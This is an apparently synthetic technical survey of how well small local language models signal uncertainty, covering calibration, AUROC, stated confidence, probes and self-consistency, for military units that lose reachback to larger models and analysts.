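# Calibration and abstention in small language models cut off from larger models and analysts

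## What a small model loses when the link to larger models and analysts is cut

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next word or piece of a word from patterns in a large body of training text. It answers nearly any question, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. How far a user can rely on it without checking every reply depends partly on calibration and abstention. Calibration is how closely the probability a model attaches to its answers matches how often they are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Abstention means giving no answer because the answer is too likely to be wrong. It differs from a policy refusal, in which a model declines a request because it was trained to treat that request as harmful.

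Calibration and abstention matter most where nobody else can check the answer. Armed forces and their suppliers are preparing small models for units that may lose their network connection. Here, a small model is one that has up to about 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and runs on local hardware such as a laptop. While the connection holds, a unit can put a doubtful question to a much larger model in a data center or to an analyst in the rear. Once the connection fails, the unit has only the small model and would have to rely on that model's own signals of uncertainty instead of an outside check. Researchers have studied those signals mainly on civilian benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, so conclusions about military use have to be inferred from civilian results.

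### Reachback and why units expect to lose it

The military calls this kind of outside help reachback. The U.S. Army's manual of military terms, FM 1-02.1, defines it as obtaining products, services, forces, equipment or material "from organizations that are not forward deployed". The Army takes the definition from joint doctrine, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) has the same wording. The definition includes spare parts and reinforcements, but only information, analysis and computing are relevant to a language model.

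In the Army's manual, a request for information is an ad hoc, time-sensitive call for intelligence to support an ongoing operation. A question the model is unsure about would go to an analyst in roughly this form. The manual also describes intelligence reach, which includes support from other units and agencies both inside and outside the area of operations, so a unit that has lost contact with the rear may still be able to ask a nearby unit.

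Jamming is the most obvious way to lose the link. Jacob Wentz's CSIS article *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* describes both sides in Ukraine jamming communications, often cutting frontline units off from their headquarters. Transmitting is also dangerous, so a unit may choose to go quiet. Antennas, generators and vehicles make a command post easy to find, and Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka showed how quickly an enemy can destroy one that has revealed itself. Under radio silence, as the Army defines it, stations keep listening but do not transmit, so a unit could receive a bulletin from the rear but be unable to ask a question.

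Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, made a similar case in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*. He said that against an enemy with advanced electronic warfare he would not be able to radio back to the mainland or even to an advanced post, but that a smaller model on a laptop might still speed up planning. His account of lost communications agrees with the evidence from Ukraine, but the benefit to planning is a supplier's expectation, and he gave no figures for it. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) adds that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime, so some users of local models never had the link.

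Computing power is now less of an obstacle to running models of moderate size in the field. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that local models are impractical there because the notable applications run in the cloud and local versions scale poorly to smaller devices. But FitzGerald and colleagues ran a model of 20 billion parameters at 23 tokens (word pieces) a second on a MacBook Air and at 262 on a high-end graphics card. They quote 155 for GPT-5, a large OpenAI model, over its commercial interface. Speed is no longer the main difficulty, at least on laptops of this class, but the reliability of the answers is still a problem.

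### One doubtful question, with the link and without it

Suppose a medic asks a local model what dose of a drug to give a casualty of known weight. The model writes a dose, and the software attaches a confidence score of 0.55. The unit requires a check of any answer that scores under 0.80.

When the link is up, the software passes the question to another model or to a person, which is called deferral. A larger model in a data center might reply within seconds. If its answer also looks doubtful, or if the stakes justify the wait, the question goes on to a physician or an analyst. Whichever source answers the medic probably has better knowledge than the small model, though two models trained on similar text can share a mistake. The software needs the score only to decide which questions to pass on. If it flags a correct dose, the unit loses some time and bandwidth.

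Now cut the link. The score is still 0.55, and the software has four courses open to it.

- It can answer anyway, with or without the score on the screen. The medic then carries the small model's full error rate.
- It can stay silent. The medic gets no wrong dose, but no dose either, and what that costs depends on the task.
- It can send the medic to whoever is present, such as a second medic, or to a printed dosage card. This works only if somebody nearby has the knowledge, and if people act sensibly on a low score.
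- It can queue the question until the link returns. That may be fine for a question about vehicle maintenance and is useless for a casualty who needs the drug now.

A sensible design would probably mix these, for instance by withholding the dose, pointing to the card and queueing the question for later review.

Reachback gave the medic both a warning that the first answer might be wrong and a better answer. Abstention can replace the warning but not the better answer, because the only source of answers left is the model that has just failed.

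Confident errors can also go uncaught whether or not the link is working. If the model writes a wrong dose and the score is 0.93, the laptop does not send the question on, even when it can. A connected unit has some protection against such errors only if an analyst routinely reviews its answers, including the confident ones. The quality of the score therefore matters both before and after the link fails, but a false alarm that would have delayed an answer before the failure leaves the user without one afterward.

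### What the developers of military models report

EdgeRunner AI's EdgeRunner 20B is a well-documented example of a local model built for soldiers, although at 20 billion parameters it is somewhat larger than a small model as defined above. FitzGerald and colleagues made it by further training OpenAI's publicly released gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records, mostly questions and answers that other language models had generated from military documents. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the strongest cloud models, on four test sets: 180 questions on combat arms, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. A separate judge model marks each free-text answer correct, partly correct or incorrect.

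The headline result, parity with GPT-5, needs careful interpretation. With both models at their medium reasoning setting, EdgeRunner 20B had 5.4% less error on the general set, a statistically significant win. It had 32% more error on the combat medic set, which counted as a tie because the p-value was 0.082, and 39% more on the cyber set, also a tie, with a standard error of 56 percentage points. These ties mean that the test could not distinguish the models, which does not establish that they are equally good. At the high reasoning setting, GPT-5 won the medic set outright.

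The paper's omissions are the larger problem for a disconnected unit. FitzGerald and colleagues publish error only relative to GPT-5 and withhold the absolute scores. "32% more error" could mean 13 wrong answers in a hundred where GPT-5 gives 10, or 53 where GPT-5 gives 40. They report no confidence score, measure of calibration or rate of abstention. They plan to measure how often the model deflects requests, but by deflection they mean refusing requests that the model treats as harmful. Reducing those refusals would make the model answer more often without showing which of its answers are sound.

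Two features of the work come closer to what a cut-off user needs. The EdgeRunner interface can link answers to passages in documents stored on the device, so a soldier can check an answer against its source when the right document is there. The team also ran each question in the three smaller test sets two or three times with different random seeds. Agreement between these runs could serve as a confidence signal, but the paper reports only error rates.

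A second case is a research prototype described in *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices* (2025), a paper from the MILCOM conference on military communications. The system lets a user question a database of battlefield sensor data in plain English. One language model turns the question into a database query, and a second step turns the result back into a sentence. The test data came from an Army sensing area at the Jornada Range in New Mexico, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did best among the models tried. The abstract reports a 19.4% gain in accuracy and mentions no confidence measure. The design seems to need one, because a query that runs but doesn't match the user's question will still return real data, and the second step will write that data up as fluently as it would the correct result.

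Outside evaluators have not filled the gap either. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios built from conflicts since 1945, and found that small models made for local devices broke the laws of war in close to 70% of cases. None of its four primary metrics compares a model's confidence with its correctness. They measure the quality of the decision, the share of decisions that comply with the law, the share of applicable legal constraints that the model names before it recommends an action, and the time taken. The third is the closest to a warning signal. A staff officer has reason to distrust a recommendation that omits a hospital beside the target, but will notice the omission only if they already know about the hospital.

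### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

Such a comparison can test two things, calibration and discrimination, and a model can do well on one while failing the other. Calibration, as above, is how closely confidence scores match the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their values.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in it that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers it holds:

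ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, accₖ the share of those that are right, and confₖ their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

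Two more measures describe what happens once a system uses the score to decide when to speak. Selective prediction means answering only when the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the model then answers; some papers call it participation. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered questions:

coverage = answers at or above the threshold / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers at or above the threshold / answers at or above the threshold

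Two hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one.

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. No confidence threshold can screen out the wrong answers and keep the right ones, because the model answers every question at thresholds up to 0.70 and none at higher thresholds.

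Model B has two occupied bins. In the upper one, 70 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.05. In the lower one, 30 answers have an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.85. The weighted sum is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.29, which is a very poor ECE. But every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so abstaining below 90% confidence removes all the errors.

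| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all 100 questions | 70% | 70% |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage with a threshold at 90% | 0% | 70% |
| Selective risk with a threshold at 90% | undefined, no answers | 0% |
| Lowest selective risk at any threshold that leaves some answers | 30% | 0% |

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, all of Model B's answers fall in the 80–100% bin, where average confidence is 0.92 and accuracy is 0.70. The ECE drops to 0.22, although the answers and confidence scores are the same. AUROC doesn't use bins, so it stays the same.

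Which model is better depends on who uses the number. A planner deciding whether to issue the system at all can learn from Model A's number to expect three wrong answers in ten. A medic who reads "85%" beside one of Model B's answers is badly misled, since every answer with that label is wrong. But someone with labelled test questions can repair Model B by finding out what its 85% means and relabelling it, or by setting the threshold at 90% and hiding the numbers. Relabelling cannot help Model A, because Model A gives the same number to right and wrong answers.

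This difference also affects reachback. Suppose the link is slow and can carry only 30 of the 100 questions. Model A gives no basis for choosing which to send, and a random 30 will include about 9 of its 30 errors. Model B sends its 30 lowest-scoring answers, which include all of its errors. If the larger model gets 20 of those 30 right, the unit with Model B has 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the link is cut and the threshold is set at 90%, the unit has 70 right answers, no wrong ones and 30 blanks. It loses the 20 right answers the larger model would have supplied, even though Model B ranks its answers perfectly.

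## Confidence signals read from a single answer

Models A and B each attached one confidence number to every answer. A real language model can supply several, and the software around it has to select which to read. It can use the probability the model gave to its answer, the spread of probability over the alternatives (entropy), a confidence figure the model writes, the model's yes or no when asked whether it is right, or the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. None of these requires asking the original question more than once. They differ in the access and computation they require and how well they rank right answers above wrong ones.

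### Probability of the chosen answer

Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. When a question has lettered options, software can read the logits of the letters and ignore the rest. If zₖ is the logit of option k, the probability of that option among all the options is

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

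and the confidence score is the largest p(k), which belongs to the option the model picks. This costs almost nothing, because the model computes the logits anyway. The software does need access to them. Many commercial interfaces hide them, but a unit that runs an open model on its own laptop can usually get at them.

A free-text answer, such as a drug dose, spans several tokens. The software then multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens:

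p(answer) = Πₜ p(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens)

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. It is also lower when the same answer can be worded in several ways. "500 mg" and "0.5 g" are the same dose, for example, but the probability is split between them. A low product can therefore reflect the choice of phrasing rather than uncertainty about the dose.

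*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested the multiple-choice version on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It gives no AUROC, but its error rates allow a rough estimate of how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. When a fixed threshold withheld about the least confident tenth of the answers, the error rate among the rest fell from 12.6% to 8.7% for Qwen3-4B, from 17.6% to 13.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22.3% to 18.8% for Gemma-3-4B. These figures imply that about half of the withheld answers were wrong for each model. The withheld answers contained between 24% and 38% of all errors, compared with the 10% expected from an uninformative score, but most errors still scored above the threshold.

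In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.90 for the same kind of signal in a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on factual questions with four options. One of the wrong options in each question was unrelated to the topic, which may have made the task easier. The result shows that answer probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones well, but it isn't evidence that they do so in a 4-billion-parameter model.

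A model's measured confidence also depends on where in the reply the software reads the probability, and on whether it rescales that probability over the answer letters. Suppose a model is about to write a sentence, so it gives 0.90 to "The", 0.06 to "A" and 0.04 to the other three letters together. The raw probability of A is 0.06, but its share among the four letters is 0.60. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, point out that papers report calibration for both versions under the same name. They computed both for five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks with five prompt wordings each. Switching versions changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. For Mistral-7B on one sentiment task, it went from 0.891 to 0.066 on the same replies.

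A related failure occurs when a prompt asks the model to reason before answering. Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring program read the first character of each reply, which was now the start of a word like "Let" or "First", and measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Accuracy recovered fully when they appended "Final answer:" to the same reasoning and had the model produce one letter. Software that reads a confidence score from a reasoning model would also have to take the score from that later position.

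### Token entropy

The probability of the chosen option ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and with four options it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when they are equally likely. If a model gives 0.60 to one option and 0.40 to another, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it splits the 0.40 evenly among the other three options instead, the entropy is 1.60 bits, although the top probability is the same. Calculating entropy takes no extra run of the model, but it requires the probabilities of all the options, and an interface that returns only the top few may omit some of them.

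The extra detail made almost no difference to Salem and colleagues' results. Their main test uses labelled questions to find the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate under 10%, with a statistical margin, and then counts how many new questions the model still answers. Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of them with the probability of the chosen option, 85.0% with token entropy, and 84.1% with the gap between the two most probable options. With only four options, a high top probability leaves little for the other three, so all three scores rank questions in much the same order. Entropy could add more in free text, where software can average it over many tokens, but it doesn't help with a small model whose entropy stays near zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

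### Stated confidence

The software can also ask the model to write a confidence figure beside its answer, say "B, 85", and divide by 100:

c = stated number / 100

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works through any text interface. It adds only a few tokens if the model gives the number with its answer, or one more call if the software requests it afterward. But the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text, so a stated "85" may not match the probability the model gave to answer B.

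Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested this signal under conditions close to those of a disconnected laptop. Shen ran eleven models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in their default quantized builds on a MacBook Air with 32 GB of memory. Each question took between 0.14 and 2.55 seconds on average. The sampling temperature was zero, so each model gave its most probable reply. The models answered 1,471 questions from ARC-Challenge and 817 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people with a common misconception would answer wrongly. This produced 25,168 predictions.

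Before running any model, Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA items. A program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%, but it scored 24.8% after Shen shuffled the options. Anyone who builds a multiple-choice test for a military model could make the same mistake, and a model that tends to pick the first letter would look accurate and well informed.

The table gives accuracy and AUROC on the 1,271 ARC-Challenge and 617 TruthfulQA questions that Shen kept for testing.

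| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.629 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.503 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.468 |
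| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.489 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.527 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.640 |

Below 2 billion parameters, stated confidence ranks answers about as well as chance. The values under 0.5 are probably noise, because on 617 questions an uninformative score would often be as far from 0.5 as Llama3.2-3B's 0.468. The best results are between 0.63 and 0.66. At 0.655, a right answer ranks above a wrong one about two times in three.

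A model can be accurate even when its stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, with about 137 errors, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. If a unit withheld the tenth of its answers with the lowest stated confidence, it would probably remove about a tenth of the errors and about a tenth of the right answers. This is close to Model A, except that Gemma3-12B's stated confidence varies from answer to answer.

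The stated confidences bunch together, which helps explain the poor ranking. The median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on each benchmark, and the models used only about 20 distinct values on average, so many right and wrong answers tied. The prompt's wording also affects the ranking. When Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with a reworded prompt, their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.58. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B, had scored 0.629 with the original prompt.

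Shen did not use token probabilities because deployed systems often hide them, so the low AUROCs apply to stated confidence and don't show that small models lack usable signals. Salem and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge. When they ranked answers by the probability of the chosen option, about half of the least confident tenth were wrong. Stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.538 could hardly concentrate errors that much. The comparison is indirect, because Salem and colleagues ran the model at 16-bit precision with a different prompt, but it suggests that a unit with access to the logits should try them before relying on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than answer probabilities did in four large models.

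### Stated and token-level confidence on the same questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared models' token confidence with their stated confidence. They recorded token confidence at the first answer token, normalized over the valid letters, and then asked the model in a follow-up call to state its confidence as a probability between 0 and 1. The gap was widest on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark with ten options per question, where the five models got between 16% and 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence.

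| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ECE of token confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Token confidence matched actual accuracy more closely than stated confidence did in all five models, though it was still badly off in Gemma-3-4B. On the other four benchmarks, which were easier, the difference in ECE was usually small and favored neither measure consistently. Stated confidence failed worst on the questions where a warning would have been most useful, when the model spread its probability over many options but still wrote a high figure.

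These are ECE values, and a model can have a poor ECE yet still rank its answers perfectly, as Model B did. Shen's results make this unlikely for small models, but Karmakar and Chatterjee's table does not rule it out.

Some replies contained no confidence figure that the software could read. With one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a usable number in 0.2% of replies on one benchmark, 0.6% on another and 4.6% on a third. With other wordings, the share of usable replies ranged from 29% to 100%. An average over all the wordings would be 60% to 70%, which would make the model look mediocre and hide the fact that one prompt almost always failed. Shen found the same problem in Llama3.2-1B, which followed the requested format in 27.7% of replies. A more lenient parser recovered a confidence figure from 71.6%.

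If a reply has no recoverable answer or score, Shen's design sends it to a person. When the link is down, a formatting fault leaves a blank on the medic's screen even if the dose was right. Logits avoid this fault because the software reads them as numbers instead of parsing text.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another option is to put the question back to the model as a yes-or-no matter and read the probability of "Yes". Researchers call the result P(True):

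P(True) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

The prompt usually contains the question and the model's own answer. The software makes one more pass through the model and reads the logits of two tokens, which takes far less time than generating a second answer unless the model reasons before it replies.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested a variant in which the prompt contains only the question, without an answer, and asks whether the model can answer it correctly. This fits their aim of predicting how often a model gets a question right over many attempts. A perfect score for question x equals μ(x), the probability that the model answers x correctly. They estimated μ(x) from 100 sampled answers to each question.

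That target differs from the one a medic cares about. Suppose a model gets a dosage question right in 60 of 100 attempts. The perfect score is 0.60, and it is 0.60 whether the dose now on the screen is one of the 60 right ones or one of the 40 wrong ones. Yang and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and target, and proved how the two targets are related:

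Brier score against single answers = Brier score against μ + average of μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the part of the error that comes from random variation between attempts. For the dosage question it is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, as Shen did, makes the model give essentially the same answer every time, so the term disappears.

P(True) was a weak signal on this test. Across three models and seven benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found Spearman correlations between P(True) and μ of −0.06 to 0.48, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The P(True) values themselves were also often wrong. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 3.1% of SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its P(True) had a Brier score of 0.60 there, about twice the 0.31 that random numbers would get, which means it mostly replied "Yes". P(True) might do better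 if the model were shown its own answer, since the model would then have a specific claim to judge.

### A probe trained on internal activations

A probe bypasses the model's output. As the model reads a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds them up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

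Here h is the vector of activations, and w and b are weights that developers fit on questions with known results. Yang and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the question and averaged them over all layers. For Olmo-3-7B this gives a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 weights.

Reading a probe takes less computation than generating a single token, but to train one, developers need open weights, software that exposes the activations, and thousands of labelled questions (7,473 for the general-knowledge benchmark TriviaQA), each with a set of sampled answers. Yang and colleagues found that 10 samples per question worked about as well as 100, and that one 20 GB graphics card was enough for training.

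The activations probably contain useful information about confidence. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations of Gemma 3 27B over 25 questions with high answer probabilities and subtracted the average over 25 questions with low ones. When they added the resulting vector to the activations on new questions, the model chose an offered "no answer" option 7.0% of the time. When they subtracted the vector instead, the model chose that option 66.5% of the time. They also report that answer probabilities and stated confidence each preserve only part of the confidence information in the activations. All of this evidence comes from models well above 14 billion parameters.

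The table gives Spearman correlations from Yang and colleagues for a factual benchmark (TriviaQA), a broad exam benchmark (MMLU) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA).

| Model | Benchmark | Stated confidence | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B | MMLU | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GPQA | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
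| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

For the two models that count as small here, the probe ranks questions best in five of six rows. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence ranks them best in all three. This matters for soldiers' systems because FitzGerald and colleagues built EdgeRunner 20B from gpt-oss-20b. A developer could easily test whether stated confidence still ranks questions well after the extra military training. The same prompt invited all three models to reason about their uncertainty before giving a figure, but only gpt-oss-20b did well, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the result.

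### Why two studies disagree about probes

Salem and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about probes. In their test with Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, the model could answer 5.0% of questions within the 10% error limit when a linear probe was the confidence signal, compared with 84.9% when the signal was the probability of the chosen option. They do not say which layers the probe read or what data it was trained on, so the cause of the gap can only be inferred.

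The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues compared the probe with stated confidence and P(True), but not with the probability of the chosen answer, which beat the probe in the other study. A probe could be better than stated confidence and still be worse than that probability.

Task format probably widens the gap. On a four-option question, the option probabilities directly compare the possible answers, and no probability is lost to other wordings, so they are hard to improve on. On an open question like those in TriviaQA, the answer's probability depends partly on its phrasing, which doesn't affect a probe that reads only the question. Such a probe estimates how hard the question is for the model, which is more useful when difficulty varies widely than when the model gets 87% of the questions right.

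The two measures also assess different things. On ARC-Challenge, a hypothetical probe that behaved like Model A and gave every question a confidence of 0.874, the model's overall accuracy, would have a Brier score of 0.11. That is far better than random numbers would score, yet the probe would be worthless under a 10% error limit. But this cannot be the full explanation, since correlations of 0.47 to 0.64 on TriviaQA and MMLU show that Yang and colleagues' probes did rank questions for the two smaller models.

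The probe's poor result must come from a poor ordering of its scores or from many tied scores. Salem and colleagues blame poor calibration, but their method picks its threshold from the ordering, so stretching or shifting the scores would leave the same questions above it. The error rates also fit a poor ordering. They exceeded 10% in a tenth of the trials but averaged only 1.3%, so those trials account for at least 1.0 of the 1.3 points, and the rest let through almost no errors. This is roughly what would happen with a random ordering, because the method would usually fail to find a safe threshold but would occasionally accept one by luck and then make errors at the model's ordinary rate.

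Too little training data could explain a near-random ordering. The version of ARC-Challenge that Salem and colleagues used has 1,172 questions, so an error rate of 12.6% gives fewer than 150 wrong answers to learn from. Yang and colleagues' weakest probe ranking, −0.01 for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, came from a multiple-choice test with only 348 training questions. The probe for Olmo-3-7B reached 0.40 with the same 348 questions, so a small training set makes failure more likely but not certain.

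A change of subject can make a probe's scores less reliable than a shortage of training questions does. When Yang and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and applied it to SimpleQA, its Brier score was 0.86, against 0.03 for a probe trained on factual questions like SimpleQA's. In testing, the model solved 83% of the mathematics problems but answered only 3% of the factual questions correctly, and the probe kept giving its factual answers high scores. A developer who trains a probe on public trivia and installs it on a medic's laptop risks the same failure, and would need labelled medical questions to detect it.

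## Repeated and rephrased questions as a check

Asking the model the same question several times can be done without the open weights and labelled questions that a probe needs. If a question has one right answer and the replies differ in meaning, at least one must be wrong. Identical replies are harder to interpret, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### From several answers to one score

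The basic method is self-consistency, which measures agreement among several answers by the same model to the same question. The software runs the question k times at a sampling temperature above zero, so the model picks its tokens partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one. The software then groups the answers that mean the same, returns the answer from the largest group and uses that group's share as the confidence score:

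agreement rate = answers in the largest group / k

Suppose the software on the medic's laptop queries the model for a dose five times and gets "500 mg", "0.5 g", "500 mg", "250 mg" and "half a gram". Four of the five answers give the same dose, so the agreement rate is 0.80. Differences in wording don't lower this rate, but they did lower the score when the software multiplied token probabilities.

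Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups instead of only the largest. It applies the entropy formula for answer options, but replaces each option's probability with a group's share of the answers. The five doses give 0.72 bits. Five identical answers give 0, and five different ones give 2.32, the maximum for five samples.

Lettered answers are easy to group because the software only compares letters. For free text, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A separate language-inference model, such as DeBERTa, checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, and an answer that matches no group starts a new one. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as an alternative, but a disconnected unit couldn't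 reach it. The laptop would therefore have to store its own grouping model. If that model failed to match "0.5 g" with "500 mg", the software would wrongly report a disagreement.

When the reply is a single letter, repeated sampling adds no information beyond the logits. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.70, about 70% of many samples will be B, and five samples give only a rough estimate of that probability. Repetition is more useful when the interface hides the logits, when an answer can be worded in many ways, or when the model reasons before answering and may reach different conclusions on different runs.

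Measured gains roughly fit this account. Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested models of 0.27 to 8 billion parameters in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, semantic entropy over ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.611, against 0.595 for the token entropy of a single answer. The figures were 0.804 and 0.779 on TriviaQA without supporting text, and 0.728 and 0.584 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the models write out their working. The averages cover slightly different sets of models, so only the mathematics gap is wide enough to rely on. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Cole and colleagues, in which agreement among samples generally worked better than likelihood scores for deciding which questions to answer, particularly ambiguous ones.

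Voting can also improve answers without producing a useful score. In *SCOPE* (2026), models judged which of two replies was better. A majority vote over five samples was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the paper's own method, but the agreement rate had an AUROC of 0.5 or less in five of six tests. With two options and five samples, the rate can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Many right and wrong answers therefore get the same rate.

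A second signal, such as stated confidence, may help more than extra samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that combining self-consistency with stated confidence, using the fewest samples, gave a higher average AUROC than self-consistency alone with the most. This was true in every set of tasks, by 2.7 to 8 percentage points. The advantage may not hold below 2 billion parameters, where Shen found stated confidence almost useless.

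### Time and energy on a local device

*The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) found that the energy a model uses per token was consistent across three answer lengths, so five answers use about five times the energy of one. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) measured 0.45 joules per token for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.93 for Gemma-2-2B on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer board, limited to 15 watts. At the Llama model's rate, a 256-token answer takes about 115 joules, and five take about 576. A 50-watt-hour battery holds 180,000 joules, enough for about 1,560 single answers or 310 five-answer checks if it powered nothing else.

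The delay may matter more than the battery use. The same Llama model wrote 256 tokens in about 2 seconds on an Apple M2 computer, so five answers in a row would take about 10 seconds. In Shen's laptop tests, the slowest model averaged 2.55 seconds for a short reply, or nearly 13 seconds for five. Generating the samples in parallel can save time, but some 8-bit models give different answers depending on what else is in the batch. A medic looking up a dose can probably wait 13 seconds, but the wait would be much longer if a model of that size wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each sample.

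### Seven approaches in models of up to 1 billion parameters

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested four models at the bottom of the size range: SmolLM2-360M, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma3-1B. Mudgal paired them with larger "expert" models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, making seven pairs. Each pair answered questions from five benchmarks: yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), sentence completion (HellaSwag), two levels of school science (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande). The models ran unquantized on one Apple computer.

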